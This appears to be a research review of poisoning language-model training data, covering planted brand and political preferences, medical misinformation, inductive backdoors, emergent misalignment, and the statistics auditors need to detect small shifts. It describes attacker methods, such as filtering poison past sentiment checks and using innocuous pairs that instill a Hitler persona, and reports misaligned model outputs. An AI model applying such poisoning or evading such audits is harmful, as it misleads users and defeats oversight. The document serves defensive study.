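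The format of the poison made little difference to the base models. Passages without labels such as "User" and "Assistant" raised the largest model's preference by 18.2 points, but almost no effect remained after fine-tuning (−0.3 points). In the smallest model, 9.0 points remained. An attacker who omits the labels to make the text look natural may therefore lose some of the lasting effect, at least in larger models.

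Larger models saw more poison at the same rate because they trained on more text. Multiplying the training tokens by the poison rate gives the approximate number of poison tokens, which predicts the base models' tilt much better than the rate does:

| Poison tokens | Model | Poison rate | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
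| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The models with 65 million and 709 million parameters had similar tilts after similar amounts of poison, although the poison rates differed tenfold. Above about 2.6 million tokens, more poison made almost no difference. Souly and colleagues similarly found that a backdoor depends on the poison count, but here there was no trigger. The similar tilts don't prove that the amount of poison matters rather than the rate, because model size and the amount of clean text increased together. Larger models may learn more from each passage while the extra clean text weakens what they learn, and the two effects could cancel out. Training one model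 size for different lengths of time would separate them.

### A preference that depended on the poison rate

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for a preference planted in fine-tuning. They told one model to love a certain person, country or religion, and had it write very short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, using keyword searches and a model that rated each answer for positive sentiment towards the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. One example defines an API as "A software intermediary."

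They fine-tuned other models on this text and asked them 50 variants of "Name your favourite…". Models trained on similar answers from a writer without the secret instruction almost never named the target. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, named Ronald Reagan in 80% of its answers after training on the pro-Reagan data, even though the researchers had discarded a random tenth of it. The equivalent figures were 64% for Catholicism, 50% for the United Kingdom and 33% for Stalin. All the training texts had a sentiment score of zero, so that score doesn't show that a text is harmless to train on.

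The strength of the effect was hard to predict. Three further models trained on pro-Reagan data named him in 6%, 74% and 96% of their answers. When trained on pro-Catholic data, the same models scored 38%, 40% and 12%, so the model most affected by the first dataset was the least affected by the second. In a test with 30 public figures, a model's preference tended to move more towards people it already favoured, though this pattern was weak in the largest model.

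Draganov and colleagues also counted answers naming similar targets, such as Christianity when the target was Catholicism, and asked about least favourites to check that the model wasn't just repeating the name more often. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan in 78% of its answers, but only 64% qualified under the broader count, which should also include Reagan. That can't happen if both counts use the same answers, so the researchers presumably collected separate sets. In that case, the 14-point gap gives some idea of how much the rate can vary with only 50 questions.

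To test whether the number or the proportion of poisoned examples mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3, an open model from Google, on pro-Catholic data. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, so doubling the number while keeping the proportion at 40% did not visibly help the attacker. The type of request also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, the model named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones.

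This attack probably differs from backdoors because the clean examples counteract the planted preference. They can't counteract a backdoor when they never contain its trigger. Each ordinary short answer trains the model to write as it would without the preference, which slightly weakens that preference. Replacing the clean examples with poisoned answers to narrow questions made the attack stronger, which fits this explanation, although those answers may also have taught the model some of the preference.

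The same reasoning could explain why the count seems to matter in the experiment with rival companies. Most web text doesn't address whether Citroën is better than Renault, so adding more of it hardly counteracts the poison. If so, the effect depends on the poisoned share of the text on the topic, which neither experiment measured. The evidence from Phantom Transfer is also fairly thin, because the comparison used only two dataset sizes, one target and one model.

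Direct questions exposed the planted preference more easily than a general audit did. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another and a third scores the conversation, gave the poisoned models about the same scores as the clean one. When the researchers asked questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a model grader flagged every test of the poisoned models as suspicious, but also 30% of the tests of the clean one. An auditor without a clean model for comparison would have trouble interpreting either result.

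### False medical claims

Corrupted training data can be dangerous when it leads a model to give wrong medical advice. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with AI-written medical misinformation. Clinicians then judged the trained models' answers for harm. The main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles about vaccines led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

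That wording could mean an increase of 4.8 percentage points or a relative increase of 4.8%. If a clean model gave harmful answers 5% of the time, the poisoned model would do so 9.8% of the time on the first reading and 5.2% on the second. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same poison rate, but this doesn't show which reading is right, because a clean model also makes mistakes and an incorrect answer isn't always harmful. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the test prompts as adversarial, so the increase may be smaller for real patients' questions.

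According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's researchers work, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned ones. This is unsurprising if a benchmark covers all of medicine. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's questions are about vaccines, and poisoning changes a model's answers to 5% of those from right to wrong. The overall score then falls by 0.1 percentage points, or one question in a thousand. Most such benchmarks are also multiple choice, and a model may pick the right option from a list but still make false claims when it writes freely.

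Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. At the same article length, this is again 0.001% of the data, so the estimate assumes that harm depends on the poison rate. If harm depends on the number of poisoned articles, 2,000 might be enough. If it depends on the poisoned share of text about vaccines, the number needed depends on how much accurate vaccine text the training set contains.

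### Effects beyond the poisoned subject

The poisoned medical models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover, according to TechSpot. Fine-tuning can spread a change much further. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. According to the abstract, quoted in full in Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century when asked about other things, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

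One explanation is that a general change can be easier to learn than a narrow one. The model was trained on plenty of text by 19th-century writers, who used old bird names and also wrote about telegraphs. It was probably trained on very little text by people who use old bird names but are otherwise modern. If further training makes the model more likely to write like a 19th-century author, the model can fit the examples without learning a special rule about birds.

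The same study suggests how an attacker could exploit this. The researchers wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs containing details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single pair was harmful or identified him. A model fine-tuned on the pairs adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. An auditor who read the data would have no obvious harmful topic to test.

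Training a model on examples of bad behaviour in one field can also lead to bad behaviour in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how another team discovered this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to use violence to make money quickly and calls to eradicate humanity.

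The effect varies greatly between models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping training early often avoided the problem.

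Most studies have measured the effect with the same eight open-ended questions, or an extended set of 56, and a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues tested whether that rate misses anything. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and gave them 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out items on the subject of the training data. For each kind, they measured how far the model had moved from its original rate towards 100%:

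shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model was deceptive in 60% of its answers at first, a shift of 0.31 would raise that to 72.4%. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with good answers caused almost no shift on average, so the prompts alone don't explain the changes.

Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but their average shift towards discrimination was 0.18. Models trained on one set of bad mathematics answers also gave none, but their shift towards deception was 0.31. The rate of misaligned answers to these questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at showing which behaviour had changed. Of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained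 each combination only once, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

An auditor who tests only the expected topic could therefore find a minor problem and miss a much larger one. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are about birds, and poisoning raises the chance of a bad answer to these by 60 percentage points. That adds 60 bad answers. If it also raises the chance by 0.1 points on all other prompts, it adds about 1,000 more, which a test on bird questions alone would miss. To find them, the auditor would have to compare the model with a clean one on many unrelated subjects, checking for several kinds of misbehaviour and including some free-form answers. A change of 0.1 points on any one subject would still be very hard to detect.

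## How many answers must be tested to detect a small shift

How many answers a tester needs depends on the size of the shift, the original rate of bad answers and how often the tester can accept being wrong. Medical researchers face the same problem when they decide how many patients to put in a trial. For comparing two proportions, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula, which here gives the number of answers needed from each model:

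n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true rates, and p̄ is their average. The significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, determines z₁, which is 1.96 at the usual 5% level. The power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, determines z₂, which is 0.84 at 80% power. The first square root measures random scatter when the models' rates are equal, and the second measures it when they differ.

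If a brand's share of recommendations rises from 50% to 55%, then p̄ is 0.525 and

n = [1.96 × 0.7062 + 0.84 × 0.7053]² / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

| Clean model | Poisoned model | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 2.0% | 2.1% | 315,000 |
| 50% | 50.1% | 3.9 million |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. The last three shifts are all 0.1 percentage points, but detecting the one near 50% takes 167 times as many answers as detecting the one near zero, because a rate near 50% varies much more by chance.

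The third row is the medicine example from the start, in which users asked a million questions about one medicine and poisoning added 1,000 bad answers. Even with perfect grading, a tester would need almost a third as many questions as the users asked, and would have to put each one to both models. A model grader that catches 85.1% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1.1% of the others would raise the requirement to about 610,000 questions.

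### When a test finds nothing

If the true rate of bad answers is p, the chance that a tester reads n answers and finds no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who finds no bad answers among n can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three).

If all 3,000 tested answers are good, the upper limit on the rate of bad answers is 0.1%, which allows 100,000 bad answers in 100 million. To lower the limit to 1,000 in 100 million, the tester would need 300,000 answers without a single bad one. The rule doesn't require a clean model, but the test prompts must be a random sample of actual use, and the tester must recognise every bad answer.

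A comparison that finds no difference has a similar limit. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical answers. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers and trained a matched clean model on correct answers to the same questions, then tested whether the models would take more resources or autonomy than a task needed.

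At a poison rate of 75%, the share of acceptable answers fell by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.2 to a rise of 1.4. This interval is compatible with no effect, but also with 3.2 million extra unacceptable answers in 100 million replies to similar questions. Kaplan recommends reporting such bounds whenever a test detects no effect.

The setting of the test mattered more than its precision. With the same model's reasoning switched off, Kaplan measured a fall of 30.4 points. A larger sample with reasoning on would only have measured the small shift more exactly, so testers should try every setting that users will have.

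### Searching without knowing the topic

An auditor who doesn't know what the attacker wanted has to test many topics. With 1,000 unaffected topics and a 5% significance level, about 50 would raise a false alarm. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each topic gets a level of 0.005%. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances, so the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5%.

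The stricter level raises z₁ from 1.96 to 4.06. When the two rates are close, the number of answers for each topic then grows by a factor of about

(4.06 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 3.1

To detect the rise from 50% to 55%, the auditor needs about 4,800 answers per topic from each model, or 4.8 million in total. Someone who already knew which topic to test would need 1,560 from each model. Most of the extra answers are needed because there are so many topics, since the correction for testing them all only triples the number per topic.

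Skipping the correction is risky even with far fewer comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing model scores, reanalyses a public ranking of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours were no longer statistically significant after correction.

An auditor can roughly halve the total by testing in two rounds. The first round tests every topic without correcting for the number of topics, and the second retests the 50 or so suspicious ones with fresh answers and a correction for that smaller number. With 90% power in each round, this takes about 2.3 million answers from each model and still finds the affected topic about 80% of the time. Pooling all the topics into a single test would take about 1.6 billion answers around a 50% baseline, because a shift of 5 points on one topic in 1,000 becomes 0.005 points overall. Neither approach can detect a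 shift on a topic that is missing from the list.

### Paired prompts and log probabilities

A tester can also reduce the random scatter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of it. Some prompts are more likely than others to get a bad answer, and a model that picks its words at random may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Giving both models the same prompts removes much of the first kind. The number of prompts needed is then

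n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

where δ is the average difference to detect and K is the number of answers each model gives to each prompt. The variance ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure the scatter in each model's repeated answers. If the tester can read the probability of the relevant answer directly, the two σ² terms disappear.

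In Miller's example, each model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts, and ω² is 1/9. This implies a correlation of one third between the models, although Miller gives 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 prompts when the tester pairs the prompts and uses probabilities. The other rows apply the same assumptions to less efficient designs.

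| Design | Prompts | Sampled answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, one answer each | 4,360 | 4,360 |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| Same prompts, ten answers each | 1,260 | 12,600 |
| Different prompts, probabilities | 1,450 | None |
| Same prompts, probabilities | 969 | None |

Pairing alone reduces the number of answers needed by only 11% when each model gives a single random answer per prompt, because that randomness accounts for most of the variation. Collecting ten answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed but more than triples the total number of answers, so it is mainly useful when good prompts are scarce.

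A poisoned model and its matched clean model will usually agree much more closely than this, which makes probabilities far more useful. If the poison raises the probability of the attacker's brand by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts, about 31 paired prompts would be enough, compared with 1,560 sampled answers from each model. Detecting a shift from 50% to 50.1%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, would take about 800 paired prompts instead of 3.9 million sampled answers from each model.

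This shortcut requires a fixed answer to score, and if a model reasons first, the answer's probability isn't very informative until the model has written out its reasoning. When both models answer the same prompts and each answer is graded only as good or bad, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI programming tools, suggests McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models' grades differ. If only the poisoned model fails on b prompts and only the clean model fails on c, the difference is significant at the 5% level when (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84. With 60 such prompts, a split of 40 to 20 is significant but a split of 35 to 25 is not.

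Miller advises against reducing the scatter by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable one. If it has two options, a rise in one option's probability from 40% to 45% would then be undetectable, and a rise from 49% to 51% would look like a complete reversal.

Several versions of one question also provide less information than the same number of separate questions. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, and treated each question, rather than each wording, as the unit of analysis. With 80% power, this design could detect shifts of about 3 points when the model reasoned before answering and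 almost always gave acceptable answers, and about 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. Even in the best case, detecting a shift of 0.1 points would take about 31,000 questions.

Better grading would have helped Kaplan much less, because the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

### Variation between training runs

With enough prompts, a tester can measure the difference between two particular models almost exactly. This doesn't show that the poison caused the difference, because models from separate clean training runs also differ from each other. Similarly, in a trial with one fertilised field and one unfertilised field, weighing more plants gives a better average for each field, but the soil may have been different to begin with.

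If the rate of bad answers varies between clean training runs with a standard deviation of τ, and the poisoned runs vary equally, the number of runs needed of each kind is about

R ≈ 15.7 τ²/Δ²

where Δ is the shift to detect. This assumes so many answers per run that sampling error is negligible. The factor 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. Suppose τ is 2 percentage points. A shift of 5 points needs 2.5 runs of each kind by this formula, and four in practice, because the tester also has to estimate τ from the same few runs. A shift of 1 point needs 63 runs of each kind, and one of 0.1 points needs about 6,300.

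A test that makes no assumption about how the runs vary also needs at least four clean and four poisoned runs to reach the usual 5% threshold. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three poisoned runs score worse than all three clean ones, the probability of chance alone separating the groups this completely, in either direction, is 10%. With four of each, there are 70 possible splits, and the probability falls to 2.9%.

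*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2018 study in support of using Welch's t-test for small sets of runs, because the test doesn't assume that the two groups have equal variance. That seems sensible when testing poisoned data, since random noise can make a few training runs fail while leaving most almost unharmed.

Kaplan repeated the fine-tuning on entirely harmful answers with a second seed, and acceptable answers fell by 12.4 points instead of 12.1. The close match is encouraging, but two runs are too few to estimate the variation well. Both also started from the same finished model, so full pretraining runs could vary more.

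The right unit of observation depends on the question. A hospital choosing between two finished models only needs to know which one gives worse answers, so it can treat each prompt as a separate observation. Someone who wants to attribute the difference to the poisoned data, or predict its effect on the next model, needs repeated training runs.

### Without a matched clean model

Outsiders rarely have even one matched clean model. They can still measure the total rate of bad answers and compare it with an acceptable limit, which may be enough to decide whether to release the model. They can also compare the model with an earlier version, but ordinary updates change behaviour too. In Kaplan's experiment, the original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, and a copy fine-tuned only on correct medical advice refused 78.6%. With 35 requests, this difference was small enough to be chance, but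 an auditor using the original as the baseline could have attributed it to poisoning.

An auditor could also swap the brand names in a question to see whether the model favours one brand, or compare the model with several others. Neither method gives a reliable baseline, because clean models also have strong preferences. A large difference is therefore a reason to inspect the training data, but it doesn't prove poisoning.

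### Tests for any change in a model's output

If an earlier version of the model is available, an auditor doesn't have to guess the topic. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. They wanted to know whether companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models were running the published versions.

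Their test requires each model to answer 20 to 25 prompts, an average of ten times each. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match. If answers from different models are less similar than answers from the same model, the distributions differ. The auditor can find out how large a gap in similarity chance can produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two sets and recalculating the gap.

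In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as rounding the model's parameters. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from how a model continued Wikipedia articles. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the published models.

Small changes are harder to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five models. Each method's score was the chance that it would rate an altered copy as more different from the original than a fresh sample from the original, so guessing scores 0.5. The test of Gao and colleagues scored 0.670, and a set of algebra questions scored 0.878.

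The third method scored 0.915. It sends the single letter "x" several times and compares the average log probabilities of the reply's first token. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test of Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

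A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that uses only the generated text. It looks for prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change in the model can then visibly change the output. To find such prompts, the auditor sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that get different replies. The method performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. The researchers also tried it on 131 commercial services.

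These tests detect any kind of change, including one caused by a software update or different hardware. Two clean models from separate training runs would also fail the tests given enough answers, because their distributions are never exactly equal. If the data was poisoned before the first release, there is no earlier clean version to compare against.

*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model a provider runs, describes another test, which ranks each reply among about 100 replies from a trusted copy. This test doesn't help either if the trusted copy is poisoned.

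A test of the whole output can also miss a narrow shift. If 5% of 250 answers change only in the name of one brand, the average number of matching positions barely changes.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses behaviours too rare to appear in testing. A prompt that never gives a bad answer in testing may still have a one-in-a-million chance of giving one each time it is run. The paper estimates this chance for each prompt, measures how fast it rises among the riskiest prompts, and extrapolates the trend.

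Let p be the chance of a bad answer for the riskiest prompt in a sample of n. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln(−ln p) should rise in a straight line with ln n. Equivalently, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. With invented numbers:

| Prompts | Chance of a bad answer on the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
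| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

Between the first two rows, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Repeating that fall twice gives the forecasts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest few, was too low 72% of the time. A low forecast is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

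The method assumes that test prompts and prompts in actual use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for samples at most 1,000 times as large as the test set, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also requires many answers per prompt when the tester can't read probabilities directly. In one experiment, they drew 100 to 500 answers to each prompt.

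A backdoor probably breaks the trend. If no test prompt contains anything like the trigger, the ten riskiest prompts provide no information about the backdoor. When the effect is diffuse, the extra harm comes from many ordinary prompts rather than a few extreme ones, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt may barely change even though the average rate has risen enough to add thousands of bad answers.

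## From changed answers to wrong decisions and injury

Poisoning can change a model's direct answers far more than the decisions based on them, as Tian and Rizoiu found with capital cities. In their guessing game, a fixed rule determines each decision from the model's answers, so a decision can change only if those answers change.

### The capital-city game

The researchers trained models on texts that matched row by row. Where the clean model's text gave Paris as the capital of France, for example, the poisoned model's text gave Berlin. In the main comparison, each affected country got 1,000 such statements, and neither text mentioned the game. A round of the game has four steps:

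1. A program lays out eight cards, each with the name of a city. One is the true capital, one is the false capital, and six are capitals of other countries.
2. It gives each card a code of seven binary digits. Any two codes differ in exactly four places.
3. For each place in the code, it asks the model whether the country's capital is one of the four cities with a 1 there. It also asks about the other four cities and compares the results, which cancels any general preference for answering "true".
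4. It picks the card whose code is closest to the model's seven answers.

One wrong answer can't change which capital is picked. The true and false capitals are on opposite sides in four of the seven questions. The false one can be picked over the true one only if the model's answers match it in at least three of those four, or in two if the tie-break also favors it.

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

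| Model | False answers to direct questions, poisoned | False picks, clean → poisoned | Correct picks, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
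| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The smallest model shows why false picks were so much rarer than false answers to direct questions. On a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards after poisoning, compared with about 28% for clean models. If its four relevant answers were independent, at least three would favour the false capital on about 21% of boards:

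4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21

The same calculation gives about 7% for a clean model. Both results are close to the observed rates, although the calculation ignores ties and the other six cities.

Correct picks fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, and in nearly every model they fell by more than false picks rose. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest code may belong to a third city. Counting only the error the attacker wanted would therefore miss more than half of the damage to Gemma.

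These doses were very heavy. False statements made up about 35% of the two smallest models' training tokens, a share that an outside attacker could hardly achieve in pretraining. The gap between the effects on direct answers and on decisions is more informative than the size of either effect.

### When the direct test gives the all-clear

Some facts that passed the direct test still led to wrong decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). To find out how much the poison had changed the picks in those cases, Tian and Rizoiu calculated

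excess disagreement = T(A, P) − ½[T(A, B) + T(B, A)]

where A and B are two clean models, P is the poisoned one, and T(X, Y) is the share of boards on which X picks the true capital and Y picks the false one. Each case had 25 boards, so the 15 cases had 375. On 26 of these, a correct pick became a false one, compared with an average of 3 between the clean models. The excess is (26 − 3)/375, or 6.1%.

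In the 18 cases that failed the direct test, the excess was 6.6%. The direct test was therefore almost no help in identifying which decisions had changed, though with so few countries the true difference could be several percentage points in either direction.

MMLU exam scores also barely differed between the model trained on false capitals and its matched clean model. The model trained on a false location for the spleen scored only 0.21 points below its clean match. Only six of the exam's 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and the poisoned model correctly answered both questions about the spleen's location, even though it preferred the false location in all 12 of the researchers' own tests. The gaps also varied. With five sample questions in the prompt, the gap for capitals widened from 0.31 to 1.16 points. In one repeat, the poisoned model scored 10.4 points higher than the clean one,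 which had done unusually badly.

Retraining a corrupted model on true statements can correct its answers without correcting its decisions. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, false statements had replaced every true statement about the affected capitals. After corrective training, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same corrective training picked the right card on 88.4% of boards. Very few of the corrupted model's wrong picks were the false capital, so it seems to have lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions. When the original training had kept the true statements alongside the false ones, the corrected model scored 82.7%. This failure may therefore require an attacker who can remove true statements as well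 as add false ones.

### A false story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire-related matters, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on the false posts, three on corrected versions and three on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then gave each model 12 prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson.

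| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The three models trained on false posts gave 12 answers each and made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of them. No other model made it more than once. Training on the posts probably had some effect, but its size is very uncertain. Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false claims.

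The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts was responsible. In small samples, passages that described arrests for arson led to the false claim in 7 of 12 answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 8 of 12 when they gave 183. Passages that described charges never led to it.

Decisions based on the model's replies were still often wrong after it had mostly stopped repeating the false number, 183. A fixed rule checked whether the number of people charged, as given in the model's reply, exceeded 50 or 100. Between an early and a late point in training, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Many of the replies had changed from 183 to 133, which also exceeds both thresholds. Wrong results were also common after neutral training (68 of 96) and corrected training (48 of 96),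 and no model gave the true number at the end. The poison therefore added about 19 percentage points of error compared with neutral text, or 40 compared with corrections.

### A formula for expected harm

The expected number of extra bad answers was N × f × Δ. Two more factors turn it into harm:

expected harm = N × f × Δ × a × c

Here a is the share of changed answers that lead someone to act differently, and c is the average cost of each such action. A hypothetical case shows how the factors combine:

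| Factor | Hypothetical value | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| N, answers given | 1 billion | Developers can count them |
| f, share on the affected topic | 1 in 1,000 | Developers can estimate it from their logs, but outsiders mostly guess |
| Δ, rise in the chance of a bad answer | 2 percentage points | Measured in deliberately poisoned models, and a guess for commercial ones |
| a, share acted on | 10% | A few experiments give related figures, which vary widely |
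| c, cost of each changed action | $50 | Usually a guess |

10⁹ × 10⁻³ × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2,000 changed actions

At $50 each, the 2,000 changed actions cost $100,000. If f, Δ and a could each be three times too high or too low, the number of changed actions could be anywhere from about 74 to 54,000, before allowing for any error in the $50 figure.

Usage can be very large on some subjects. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical advice, cites OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people discussing their health with ChatGPT each week. At one answer per person per week, that would be about 12 billion answers a year. Multiplying that total by the 4.8% increase in harmful content from the vaccine experiment would be a mistake, because most health questions aren't about vaccines. Δ also has to come from questions in the form that people actually use, as the capital-city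 game shows.

### People who use biased models

The factor a is the hardest to measure in a laboratory, because the stakes are usually low and participants know they are in a study. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by working in a large public hospital in China. They randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments and tracked more than 10,000 visits.

The chatbot had a strong slant. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients used it. If the offer had no effect on the others, the changes among users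 were about six times as large:

4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 points fewer prescriptions

2.7 / 0.17 ≈ 16 points more tests

This is strong evidence that a slant can affect real decisions even when an expert stands between the chatbot and the decision. It doesn't measure a directly, because the comparison group had no chatbot, so some of the effect may come from useful information. The study also shows that a changed decision may not cause injury. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, and some of the prescriptions that patients avoided may have been unnecessary.

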